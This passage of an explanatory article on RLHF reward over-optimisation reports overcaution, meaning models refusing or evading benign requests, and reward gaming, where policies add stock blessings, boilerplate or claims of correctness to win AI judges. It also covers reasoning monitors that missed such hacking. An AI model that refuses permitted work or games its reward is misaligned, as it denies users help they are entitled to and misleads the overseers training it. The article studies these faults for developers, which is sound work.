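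The Constitutional AI paper includes something close to the second half of this test. Anthropic told a new group of workers to prefer the less evasive reply when both were equally harmless. Under these instructions, the harmlessness Elo score of a policy trained on the old comparisons fell late in training, and Bai and colleagues suspect that the policy was becoming more evasive. Another model, trained to predict red-teamers' ratings of how well their own attacks succeeded, scored the same policy as progressively less harmful. This fits the label explanation, because the policy was getting worse by the new standard while improving by something close to the old one. However, the old standard is represented by a model's predictions, and the policy may have exploited that model too.

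Evidence from best-of-N sampling also suggests that the evasiveness comes from the labels. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) tested an assistant that wrote 16 replies and kept the two that the reward model scored as least harmful. It was the hardest of their four types of assistant to provoke at every model size, but they noticed that it tended to be harmless by being evasive. Choosing from 16 samples moves the output by less than 2 nats. If evasive replies are already selected at that distance, the reward model probably prefers them among ordinary responses. Ganguli and colleagues read the outputs but didn't count evasive replies, so their observation can't show how evasiveness changes with the amount of optimisation.

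Faulty labels are therefore the better explanation for evasive replies to harmful requests. They don't explain the therapy advice as well, because someone with a minor complaint would presumably not have chosen it as the more helpful reply. A developer who finds this behaviour can compare an evasive reply with a direct answer to the same harmless prompt, checking which one the reward model scores higher and which one the labellers prefer.

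| Reward model prefers | Labellers prefer | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasive reply | Evasive reply | Faulty labels | New instructions and new comparisons |
| Evasive reply | Direct answer | Exploitation of the reward model | Less optimisation, or fresh comparisons of the policy's replies |
| Direct answer | Direct answer | Too little training on such prompts | More helpfulness prompts |

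When the reward model and the labellers both prefer the direct answer, the policy is evasive despite the reward. This fits Bai and colleagues' remark that helpfulness was under-optimised, and would explain why adding helpfulness prompts partly worked. If the labels caused the evasiveness, stopping training earlier probably won't help much, since even best-of-16 sampling selected evasive replies.

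Later work at OpenAI gives more reason to suspect the labels. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) found in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* that annotators without precise instructions fell back on their own biases, which could make a model overly cautious or judgmental. In one experiment, some annotators favoured replies about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not help users in other countries.

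Their alternative breaks the desired behaviour into true-or-false statements about a reply, such as that it contains a short apology or criticises the user. A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true. The method then adds a weighted sum of these probabilities to the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness. For a harmless request, the rules rank a refusal below an answer.

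Mu and colleagues combined safety and usefulness into one measure. The rule-based method scored best, at 97.1, compared with 95.8 for training on helpfulness alone and 91.7 for training on human safety labels. Adding human safety labels therefore produced a worse balance than leaving them out. The rule-based policy was also trained with reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning doesn't by itself make a model over-cautious.

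### Needless refusal since 2022

Needless refusals became a common complaint about chat models in 2023. Lambert cites a model that was asked how to kill a Linux process (stop a running program) and declined to help harm "Linux processes or any other living being". Anthropic's Claude 2.1 similarly declined to help kill Python processes on a server. Lambert argues that it is wrong to blame the training method for these failures, because developers set the balance between safety and other goals in their guidelines for the data. He adds that such refusals have become less prominent as developers have narrowed the range of harms they train against.

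OpenAI changed the training goal with GPT-5 in 2025. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains that earlier models had learned either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on the user's apparent intent. This made them sensitive to wording. OpenAI's o3 fully answered a neutrally worded question about igniting pyrotechnic material, but refused a slightly more suspicious version that asked for the same information.

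The new method, called safe completion, rewards a response according to

$$r = h \times s$$

where *h* is helpfulness and *s* is safety, each between 0 and 1. A response can earn a high helpfulness score by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal clearly and offering safer alternatives. The scores below are invented to show the effect on a request that the policy can't safely fulfil.

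| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| An explanation with safe alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Under this reward, the policy can score much higher than it does with a flat refusal. The response in the last row is close to what the "hostage negotiator" Anthropic wanted in 2022 would say.

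Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their safety training, one using refusals and the other safe completions, and compared them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. On malicious prompts, the safe-completion model was about as safe as the refusal-trained one, and its safe responses scored over one point higher on a four-point helpfulness scale. Part of this gain comes from the scale, which gives flat refusals the lowest score and rewards offering alternatives.

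As a more independent check, human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's safety policy compared the two models' responses to 2,000 prompts related to illicit behaviour. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%, with the rest tied. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's.

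Research more broadly has also moved toward replacing bare refusals with explanations and safer alternatives. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes this growing body of work and proposes a way to keep a model's refusals while making them more constructive.

Measures of needless refusal have also improved. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) combines 214 safe prompts from XSTest with 962 prompts from OR-Bench, a similar benchmark. A language model labels each response as a direct answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal, and both kinds of refusal count. Including indirect refusals could catch replies like the therapy advice, which a search for "I'm sorry" would miss.

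Partial answers are still hard to classify. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a five-point scale of refusal severity. A reply that declines the exact request but offers a useful, safe alternative counts as a soft refusal on that scale. The same reply could earn three points out of four on OpenAI's helpfulness scale if the alternative advanced the user's goal. Refusal rates from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers treat partial answers the same way.

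A low refusal rate isn't always good. *RefusalBench* (2026) tests 19 models on 141 prompts about biological research, plus 15 separate prompts that a well-aligned model should refuse at least 95% of the time. Without prompts like these, a model that answers everything would look ideal.

Developers now report few needless refusals in their own tests. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5's rate of refusing benign requests was among the lowest of any recent model. Anthropic later reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models, while still helping with benign and dual-use security tasks.

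Outside tests of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, gave different results. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing company Vals AI found the model refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Another tester, Artificial Analysis, found that an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered in its place on about 8% of tasks, most of them science questions.

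These results don't necessarily mean that Fable 5's policy had become evasive. Lambert notes that chat applications now use separate safety filters, which can intercept a prompt before it reaches the main model, and that system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) also affect refusals. To tell whether reinforcement learning has made a policy evasive, a developer should therefore test it without the filters and system prompt, and compare it with the initial policy on the same safe prompts.

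## Reading the outputs for boilerplate: Constitutional AI

"Constitutional AI" (Bai et al., December 2022) reports that Anthropic's next assistant was almost never evasive, but with too much training it began to scold users or comfort them in stock phrases. The "constitution" is the short list of written principles that a language model applies to judge harmlessness.

### From written principles to a reward

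The first stage is supervised. Bai and colleagues started with an assistant that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful, so it usually complied with harmful requests. They gave it a red-teaming prompt, then asked it to criticise its own reply according to a principle and rewrite the reply. Each prompt went through four rounds of criticism and revision, with one of 16 principles drawn at random for each round. Crowdworkers wrote about 42,000 of the roughly 183,000 prompts, and a language model wrote the rest. The researchers then trained a fresh language model to imitate the revised replies, along with ordinary helpful answers, and used it as the initial policy for reinforcement learning.

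The second stage produces the reward:

1. The initial policy writes two replies to each red-teaming prompt.
2. A separate language model, called the feedback model, reads the prompt, the two replies (labelled A and B) and a principle drawn at random from a second list of 16. One principle asks for the reply that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give.
3. The probabilities that the feedback model assigns to the answers "A" and "B" become the label.
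4. A reward model learns from about 183,000 of these AI-labelled comparisons and 135,000 human comparisons on helpfulness.
5. PPO trains the policy against this reward model.

The paper's appendices include replies at several stages to someone who asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught.

| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Helpful-only assistant | Practical tips for shoplifting |
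| First critique and revision | The reply now advises against theft and suggests assistance programmes and food banks |
| Second | The critique calls the reply perfect, and the revision barely changes it |
| Third | The critique wants stronger discouragement, and the revision adds "Please do not commit a crime" |
| Fourth | The critique worries that talk of illegality is too intense for young children, and the revision drops it |
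| Policy after reinforcement learning | A longer reply that condemns theft, suggests alternatives and ends "I'm here to support you however I can" |

The first revision removed the harmful content. The assistant was then repeatedly prompted to criticise a reply that hardly needed it, and it complied. The remark about children presumably came from a principle about age-appropriateness, since nothing in the request suggests a child was involved.

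The paper doesn't include the AI comparison for this prompt, but suppose the supervised model writes a mild reply and a firmer one, and the feedback model gives the firmer one a probability of 70%. The reward model would then learn to score the firmer reply about 0.85 points higher, and PPO would make replies like it more likely.

The reply after reinforcement learning is 96 words long, compared with 37 for the first revision. It is still much more useful than the reply from Anthropic's assistant trained on human harmlessness labels, which was "I'm sorry. I won't respond".

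### Harshness and stock reassurance

Bai and colleagues found that over-trained policies could respond too harshly to harmful prompts and could add boilerplate, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most of their red-teaming replies. In one example, someone asks whether white people are superior to other races. The policy firmly rejects the idea and calls it deeply harmful, then tells the user "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are" and offers to listen.

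Constitutional AI attributes the boilerplate to over-optimisation and cites Gao and colleagues' scaling study. It gives examples of the phrases but doesn't report how often they appeared, when in training they began, or how human preference changed as they spread. The examples show that the fault occurred, but a developer can't use them to decide when to stop training.

Both habits may come from the principles, although the paper doesn't trace them. Several principles are instructions for the feedback model to choose the friendlier, more polite or more cordial reply, and one in the supervised stage is an instruction to revise a reply to be more like what a caring friend or therapist would say. Reassurance fits all of these. Other principles are about choosing the less harmful reply, and harshness is compatible with them because a stronger condemnation of racism or theft rarely looks more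 harmful than a milder one.

### How a phrase can win every comparison and still be a bad habit

Suppose the feedback model compares many pairs of replies that differ only in whether they end with "you are valued", and each time gives the version with the phrase a 60% probability of being the better reply. That may be reasonable for any single reply. The reward model learns to add about 0.41 points for the phrase, and training can then change how often the policy uses it.

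| Share of red-teaming replies with the phrase | Average reward gained | Chance that two random replies both have it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.02 | 0.25% |
| 50% | 0.20 | 25% |
| 100% | 0.41 | 100% |

If 5% of the users are in distress, the first row might be the ideal policy. PPO pushes the policy towards the last row because the reward model scores one reply at a time and so doesn't penalise repetition across replies. A person reading consecutive replies would find the phrase insincere by the third. The gold judge in Raychev and colleagues' story-writing experiments also didn't penalise repetition across outputs.

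Reading a small sample of outputs will usually reveal boilerplate, though a better judge of single replies won't necessarily fix it. If a phrase occurs in half of the replies, there is a 99% chance that at least two in a sample of ten will contain it. A developer can then count the phrase in a larger sample and compare the rate with the initial policy's.

### Four corrections

Bai and colleagues describe four changes that seemed to make replies better and more varied. They judged the results qualitatively and do not report how much each change reduced harshness or boilerplate.

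The team reworded some principles to discourage accusatory or over-reactive replies, and behaviour seemed to improve. Three of the 16 principles for comparisons contain such wording, including one against replies that are "too preachy, obnoxious, or overly-reactive". Since each comparison uses one principle at random, only about 19% of comparisons included a warning of this kind. None of the principles mentions stock phrases, and the feedback model couldn't have enforced a rule against repetition across conversations anyway.

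Drawing from 16 principles gave more robust reward-model scores than using one principle for every label. Each label comes from a single principle, and the reward model averages across principles when it fits thousands of these labels. Suppose that the more reassuring response wins with a probability of 80% under four principles about friendliness and 50% under the other twelve. With only a friendliness principle, the reward model would learn a gap of 1.39 points between the two responses. With all 16, the average probability is 57.5%, and the gap falls to 0.30. Averaging therefore dilutes a preference that comes from one principle's wording, but not one that the feedback model shows under every principle.

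**Soft labels.** A hard label records only which reply won, as 1 or 0. A soft label keeps the feedback model's probability. If that probability is *p*, the pairwise loss becomes

$$-p\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

where Δ is the score of reply A minus the score of reply B. The loss is lowest when σ(Δ) = *p*, which means that

$$\Delta = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

In the example above, the soft label is always 0.6, and the reward model learns a gap of 0.41. With hard labels, the phrase would win every time. The reward model could then keep lowering its loss by widening the gap, so a slight preference would turn into near certainty.

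Bai and colleagues got much better results with soft labels. They suspect this is because the feedback model's probabilities were already fairly well calibrated, which they checked on 438 comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

In another version of the method, the feedback model generates chain-of-thought reasoning before it answers. This helped larger models identify the right reply, but it made the soft labels unreliable. The reasoning usually states which reply is better, so the probability of the final answer is near 0 or 1 even when the choice was close. When these probabilities weren't clamped, the policies learned to give more extreme replies.

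The team therefore clamped the probabilities, replacing any value outside a fixed range with the nearest endpoint. A range of 20% to 80% improved results slightly and 40% to 60% improved them further, so the paper's main results use 40% to 60%.

| Label for the winning reply | Score gap that fits it best |
|---|---|
| 100% | No finite gap |
| 99% | 4.60 |
| 80% | 1.39 |
| 60% | 0.41 |

Clamping the labels to between 40% and 60% discards information about how much better one reply is than another. Instructions for making a weapon and a slightly rude refusal could both lose to a good reply by 60% to 40%. Clamping also doesn't limit the total range of scores, because it applies only to individual labels. A 60% label corresponds to a gap of about 0.41 points, so if each of six replies beats the next by that much, the best is still about two points above the worst.

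Clamping probably made harmlessness count for less in the combined reward, because the human labels for helpfulness had no such limit, and this may explain part of the benefit. The paper doesn't separate this effect from that of reducing false confidence. A developer could do so by leaving the labels unclamped and giving harmlessness comparisons less weight.

The corrected policy still had traces of both faults. An appendix prints 16 replies from the chain-of-thought version, and four of them contain "I'm here to support you". Two of these answer people who describe abuse, where the phrase is appropriate. The other two answer the shoplifter and someone who asks whether Asians can be trusted. The reply to the question about Asians also calls the stereotypes in it "incredibly offensive" and suggests therapy. The 16 prompts aren't a random sample, so the count isn't an estimate of how common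 the phrase was.

### The crowdworkers' ratings

Crowdworkers compared 24 saved models from the training runs, making 10,274 choices on helpfulness and 8,135 on harmlessness. The policies trained with AI feedback had significantly higher harmlessness Elo scores than those trained with human feedback, and were not much less helpful. The chain-of-thought version seemed slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful than the one without.

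These scores reflect Bai and colleagues' instruction to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies. It replaced the helpful-and-harmless project's simpler instruction to choose the more harmless reply.

The new instruction can create a large lead on its own. Suppose two assistants are equally harmless in 80% of comparisons, and each is the more harmless in half of the remaining 20%. Under the old instruction, workers would choose at random in the 80%, and the assistants would tie. If one assistant is always evasive in those cases and the other never is, the second wins 90% of all comparisons under the new instruction. It then leads by about 380 Elo points, although its replies are no less harmful on average.

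Harmlessness scores from the two projects therefore can't be compared directly. The workers also came from a different supplier. Even within the Constitutional AI paper, the comparison favours AI feedback, because the human-feedback policy was trained on labels collected under the old instruction. A fair test of AI labels against human labels would need new human comparisons that follow the same standard as the principles.

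The ratings are also weak evidence about boilerplate. A reply with a reasoned objection followed by "you are valued" satisfies the workers' instructions. Workers may notice a phrase that recurs within one conversation, but they can't tell that the policy uses it with everyone.

### The 2023 follow-up

*Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a few general principles could replace a detailed list. Its nine principles are different wordings of the question of which reply is better for humanity. Most questions in the comparisons were about an AI's wish for power, survival or similar things.

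Three 175B policies trained for 500 steps on the same prompts, starting from the same partly trained helpful assistant. The first policy's reward model learned only from AI labels based on the new principles. The second's also learned from an equal number of human helpfulness comparisons. The third used the 2022 principles with human helpfulness data and labels clamped between 40% and 60%.

The first policy did best around step 250 and then became over-trained. Many of its replies began "I am not designed to" or "I am not qualified to". When asked what it would do if it were invisible for a day in a high school, the starting model proposed pranks and stealing food from the cafeteria. The policy discussed possible uses and misuses of invisibility by step 250, but by step 500 it declined to discuss the subject and offered support hotline details.

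This time crowdworkers rated the policies, and they found the first one less and less helpful as training went on. At step 250 they rated it as harmless as the third policy, but its harmlessness score later fell because their instructions were to penalise evasive answers. A model trained to predict how harmful red-teamers would find each conversation ranked the first policy as the most harmless of the three, even though crowdworkers had come to like it least.

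Kundu and colleagues think the main cause was the lack of helpfulness data in the reward model. The second policy avoided the evasiveness, which supports this. Soft labels don't explain the difference, because the first policy's reward model used them, while the second's used hard labels to match the human data. Soft labels may still help, but they didn't prevent over-training when nothing in the reward favoured a useful answer.

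### Stock phrases under newer AI judges

AI judges now supply rewards more directly. In rubric-based training, each prompt comes with a list of criteria, an AI judge decides which ones a reply meets, and the weighted total is the reward.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave such a judge known biases. In one condition, a reply earned a bonus of 0.5 whenever it contained a phrase of blessing. An ordinary judge, which gave no bonus, also scored every reply, and its scores showed whether the answers themselves were improving.

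On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, the 4B policy began exploiting the bonus for blessing the user at about step 68. Its score rose from 42.8 before training to 43.2 at the end, while a policy trained without the bias reached 47.4. Learning to bless the user prevented about nine tenths of the possible improvement. On a set of instruction-following tasks, the bonus had no effect during the run, perhaps because the policy rarely blessed the user there to begin with.

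How soon the policy began to exploit a bonus depended on how well the rewarded habit fitted with good answers. Early in the HealthBench training, blessings were about equally common in successful and unsuccessful replies. Self-praise was more common in unsuccessful ones, and the policy didn't begin to exploit a bonus for it until about step 460. Only six runs showed exploitation, so the pattern is tentative, but it suggests that inoffensive phrases like "you are valued" are among the first a policy will pick up.

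Wang and colleagues also tested ways to detect the change. Monitors that read the policy's reasoning one step at a time missed all three HealthBench cases. An AI agent that compared replies from early and late checkpoints found all six cases and dated the start of the blessings to step 75. This is good evidence for comparing checkpoints, although the agent had to find only one bias per run.

The form of the criteria can also encourage boilerplate. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found that a stronger judge gave much less undeserved credit than a weak one. Yet even with the stronger judge, evaluation with the rubric favoured the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without the rubric favoured the untrained model on 78.4%, according to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026). About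 90% of the rubric's weight was on criteria that reward a reply for including something. One typical criterion is whether the reply tells the user to consult a healthcare provider, and the survey notes that a stock disclaimer can satisfy it.

Some policies learn to address the judge more directly. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), the policy earned high scores by stating that its replies were correct. When the researchers told the judge to give no credit for such claims alone and to quote supporting text for each criterion about content, the average score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Requiring quotations works against empty claims, but it wouldn't remove "you are valued" if warmth is a criterion, because the judge could quote the phrase as evidence.

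*Rubric Dropout* (2026), which resembles Anthropic's random choice of principles, removes some criteria at random at every training step. According to *RubricArmor* (2026), this means the policy never optimises the same rubric twice. This should help when one badly written criterion causes the problem, but if most of the criteria reward additions, the remaining ones will still reward them.

Boilerplate can also begin before reinforcement learning. In *Constitution or Collapse?*, Zhang (2025) repeated the Constitutional AI procedure on a much smaller model, Llama 3-8B, using direct preference optimisation instead of PPO. Attacks on the model succeeded 42% of the time, down from 71%, but some replies ended by repeatedly wishing the user a great day. Zhang blames repeated emojis in the supervised revisions, which the model had learned to imitate. Retraining without the emojis would test this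 explanation, but Zhang leaves that for later work. Developers who find a stock phrase should therefore check whether the initial policy already used it before blaming the reward.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a similar habit through several models. ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. An optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, making them nearly 80 times as frequent there as elsewhere. To find the cause, OpenAI compared training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, the reward for the Nerdy personality was higher for outputs that mentioned the creatures. OpenAI doesn't say whether an AI judge supplied that reward.

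The reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, but the habit grew at nearly the same relative rate without that personality. Some of the model's own outputs then became supervised training data, which reinforced the habit. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words from the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4 had after the Nerdy personality was gone.

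## Limiting how far the policy moves: KL penalties and InstructGPT

A KL penalty lowers the reward for any move away from the initial policy, so it works even against faults nobody has noticed, whereas rewording a principle or softening labels corrects a fault that somebody has already found. Lambert describes it as the most popular restraint in RLHF as of 2026. The developer has to choose its coefficient, β, and the early papers used very different values.

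### Comparing coefficients

The coefficient is the number of reward points subtracted for each nat of KL divergence. The last column of the table gives the preference that the reward model would predict for a response that scores that many points higher than another.

| Experiment | β | Price of 10 nats | Equivalent preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summarization, strongest penalty | 0.35 | 3.5 points | 97% |
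| OpenAI summarization, weakest penalty | 0.05 | 0.5 points | 62% |
| InstructGPT | 0.02 | 0.2 points | 55% |
| Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless assistant | 0.001 | 0.01 points | 50.2% |

OpenAI's summarization policies ended at a KL divergence of 1.8 nats from their starting policy with the strongest KL penalty and 19 nats with the weakest. At Anthropic's setting, a policy that moved 100 nats would lose only 0.1 points of reward. A difference of 0.1 points between two responses' scores corresponds to a predicted preference of just 52.5% for the higher-scoring one.

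The table can't be used to rank the papers by strictness, because their reward scales differ. Doubling every reward without changing β makes the penalty half as strict. The reward and β affect the optimal policy only through their ratio, in the factor $e^{r/\beta}$.

Response lengths also differ, which matters because KL divergence adds up over tokens. A divergence of 19 nats is about 0.4 nats per token in a 48-token summary, but only about 0.04 in a 500-token answer. InstructGPT's response limit was about 1,000 tokens, far above those in the other two projects. A developer copying a coefficient from a paper should therefore check both the spread of the reward scores and the length of the responses.

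Within one setup, a small change in β can have a large effect. If the reward grows as $a\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the next nat earns about $a/(2\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}})$ points, and moving further stops paying when this falls to β:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \left(\frac{a}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

Halving β should therefore quadruple the distance. In the summarization experiment, halving it from 0.10 to 0.05 increased the distance fivefold, from 3.8 nats to 19.0. If the reward rises by one point over the first nat, the policy would stop at 250,000 nats with Anthropic's coefficient of 0.001. Anthropic's penalty was therefore probably too weak to matter, and the length of the run determined how far the policy moved.

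### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues started from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, in sizes of 1.3B, 6B and 175B parameters. They trained all three policies against 6B reward models because 175B reward models were less stable. The reward model learned from rankings of replies to about 33,000 prompts, and most of those replies came from supervised policies. The team then ran PPO for 256,000 episodes of one reply each, on about 31,000 prompts from customers, and applied the KL penalty at every token.

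Labellers preferred the 175B InstructGPT to the 175B GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of the desired behaviour. They even preferred the 1.3B InstructGPT to the 175B GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should come only from a supplied text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

However, the labellers were told to put helpfulness first when labelling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A disappointing rating could therefore come from the change in instructions, even if the policy had not exploited the reward model.

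### Lost skills and the pretraining mix

PPO made the policy worse at several standard language tests. These are the 175B models' scores when the prompt included a few worked examples.

| Test | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO with pretraining data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0, questions about a passage | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, passage questions that need reasoning | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
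| HellaSwag, choosing a plausible continuation | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The last column shows the correction that OpenAI adopted. Alongside each PPO update, the team also trained the policy to predict ordinary text from GPT-3's original training data. This adds a term to the objective:

$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{pretraining data}}\big[\log \pi(x)\big]$$

Ouyang and colleagues set γ to 27.8 and used eight pretraining examples for every PPO episode, which doubled the training time. Adding the pretraining examples hardly changed labellers' preferences. By default, "InstructGPT" refers to the models trained with this mix.

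The team also tested whether a stronger KL penalty could restore the SQuAD and DROP scores, as mixing in pretraining data did. Using the 1.3B model without the pretraining mix, they raised β as far as 2.0, a hundred times the default. They measured KL divergence from the original GPT-3 because the supervised model might already have lost some skills. The reward on validation prompts dropped significantly, yet the scores never fully recovered. With the pretraining mix, any γ of at least 20 restored both scores, and at a suitable value the reward fell only slightly.

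A likely explanation is that the penalty measures changes only on the prompts used in reinforcement learning. Questions that must be answered from a supplied passage made up 2.6% of the customer prompts that labellers categorised, so the policy can get much worse at them with little increase in its average KL divergence. Pretraining text covers a far wider range of tasks.

This loss of skill is different from over-optimisation. The reward model never scored the SQuAD answers, and labellers liked the policies about equally with and without the pretraining mix. A policy can lose the ability to translate French while its replies to typical customers keep improving. If benchmark scores fall but human ratings on the training prompts do not, the developer should add pretraining data before raising β.

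Training length still mattered with the mix. When the team doubled the 1.3B model's run to 512,000 episodes, its SQuAD and DROP scores started above GPT-3's but drifted slightly below them.

### Over-hedging

InstructGPT sometimes hedged when a question had a fairly clear answer. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the 175B model replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. It listed the cannonball's size, weight and density among the unknowns, then said that the pumpkin might break. GPT-3's answer was worse, since it described the pumpkin as a strong magnet.

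Ouyang and colleagues suspect that InstructGPT's hedging comes partly from their instructions to labellers. They told labellers to reward epistemic humility (admitting uncertainty), so labellers may have tended to choose hedged replies, and the reward model learned that preference. If so, the fault is a mismatch between the labels and what the researchers wanted.

A KL penalty is a poor remedy for this because it weakens both good and bad changes. Suppose a correct answer adds 1 point to the score and hedging adds 0.5, whatever else the reply contains. β then affects the optimal policy as follows:

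| β | Odds of a correct answer multiplied by | Odds of hedging multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 2.7 |
| 1.0 | 2.7 | 1.6 |

Doubling the KL coefficient β reduces the hedging but also loses much of the gain in correct answers. No value of β removes the hedging and keeps the gain, because the penalty does not distinguish the change the developers wanted from the one they didn't.

A related fault, accepting false premises, needed a different correction. When someone asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT offered several theories about the benefits. Ouyang and colleagues think this happened because few training prompts contained false premises. They proposed collecting prompts designed to expose both faults. Their instructions for the final evaluation already said that a reply to a question about why Hillary Clinton went to jail should reject the premise,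 not say that the reason is unclear. Training labels that followed this instruction would teach the policy to reject false premises, which a KL penalty can't do.

The paper doesn't report how often the policy hedged at different points in training, so PPO may have exaggerated a mild preference for hedging as well as learning it.

### What the held-out labellers showed

To test whether the reward model had learned the quirks of particular people, Ouyang and colleagues divided their labellers into five groups. They trained reward models on four groups' choices and tested them on the fifth's, repeating this for each group. The reward models predicted 69.6% of choices by labellers in the held-out group, compared with 72.4% for those whose labels they had learned from. (An appendix attaches these two figures to the opposite groups, presumably by mistake.)

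The small drop makes it unlikely that the reward model mainly memorised individual tastes. But it doesn't rule out over-optimisation, because most of the replies came from supervised policies, and the reward model might still fail on replies from a heavily trained policy. It also wouldn't reveal the effect of the instruction about humility, because every group had received similar instructions.

A second test did use the trained policies' replies. OpenAI hired new labellers from the same suppliers without giving them a screening test. These labellers, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original labellers. This shows that the improvement extends to other people working under similar instructions. However, a policy can be well past its peak and still beat GPT-3, so this test can't detect moderate over-optimisation.

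### Penalty or early stopping?

InstructGPT's best human evidence about the KL penalty is a graph of labellers' ratings, on a scale of 1 to 7, for policies trained with different values of the penalty coefficient β. Ratings were poor when β was 0 or 2, and best when it was about 0.01 to 0.02. All of these policies used the pretraining mix.

The InstructGPT paper has no equivalent graph of human ratings against KL divergence, so the ratings can't show at how many nats quality peaked, or whether the final model was before or after that point. They also don't explain why the unpenalised policy did badly. It may have passed a good checkpoint early on and then continued too far, in which case stopping training sooner would have worked just as well as a penalty.

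Gao and colleagues tested the effect of KL penalties with their simulated judge, training 1.2B policies against a 1.2B proxy reward model at various penalty strengths. The gold score at a given KL divergence was the same with or without a penalty. A stronger penalty only made KL divergence level off sooner, which had the same effect on quality as early stopping.

The penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence, plausibly because it discourages changes that increase KL divergence without raising the reward, which leaves more room for changes that do raise it. In this experiment, the higher proxy score brought no improvement in quality, so a developer should not use it to choose between a penalised and an unpenalised run at the same KL divergence.

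If the result holds generally, finding a good policy takes less compute with early stopping than with a penalty. One unpenalised run with saved checkpoints covers a range of distances, whereas testing five penalties takes five runs. A penalty is more useful when nobody can evaluate checkpoints during the run, because it can make the policy settle at some distance on its own. But Gao and colleagues had some evidence that their result was particularly sensitive to training settings, so a developer should test at least one penalised run before relying on the result.

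### When a small KL divergence is not safe

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that a policy can gain an enormous amount of false reward even when its KL divergence from the starting model is small. They treat the reward as true quality plus an error. The result holds when the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of a very large error shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve.

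Suppose the chance that the reward model's error is larger than *t* points is 1/*t*³ under the initial policy. A new policy could behave almost exactly like the initial one but occasionally give a response on which the reward model's error is huge.

| Error exceeds | Share of such responses before | Share after | Reward gained | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 points | 1 in a billion | 1% | Over 10 points | 0.15 nats |
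| 100,000 points | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 0.01% | Over 10 points | 0.0024 nats |
| 10 million points | 1 in 10²¹ | 0.0001% | Over 10 points | 0.00003 nats |

The gain in reward stays above 10 points while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero. Nearly all the responses are the same as before, so true quality is no better than at the start. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. If the errors were instead light-tailed, with probability $e^{-t}$ of exceeding *t*, each row would require a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

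But they also proved that if quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty enough raises true quality to any desired level.

To find out which case applies, the researchers examined two open reward models, with 1.4B and 7B parameters. The 7B model's scores for 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat roughly followed a bell curve, so they looked light-tailed. The researchers then searched for texts with extreme scores, and the best one they found scored only about 1.9 points above Llama's average. A policy that used it 1% of the time would gain about 0.02 points and move more than 13 nats. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, so it doesn't rule out larger errors elsewhere.

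This makes catastrophic Goodhart an unlikely explanation for the declines in the early papers. PPO might also never find such a policy, because it trains only on responses the policy generates, and a one-in-a-billion response would probably not appear during training.

However, light tails don't prevent over-optimisation, because errors usually depend on quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the reward model scores very good and very bad responses exactly but scores mediocre ones erratically. With enough optimisation, the highest scores go to mediocre responses that the model happens to overrate, and average quality falls back to its starting level. The errors average zero at every level of quality, so a check for overall bias would not detect the problem.

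Capping the reward prevents the catastrophic case but can introduce a new error. Kwa and colleagues point out that capped rewards would give a stock-trading system no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

### A stronger penalty with a guarantee

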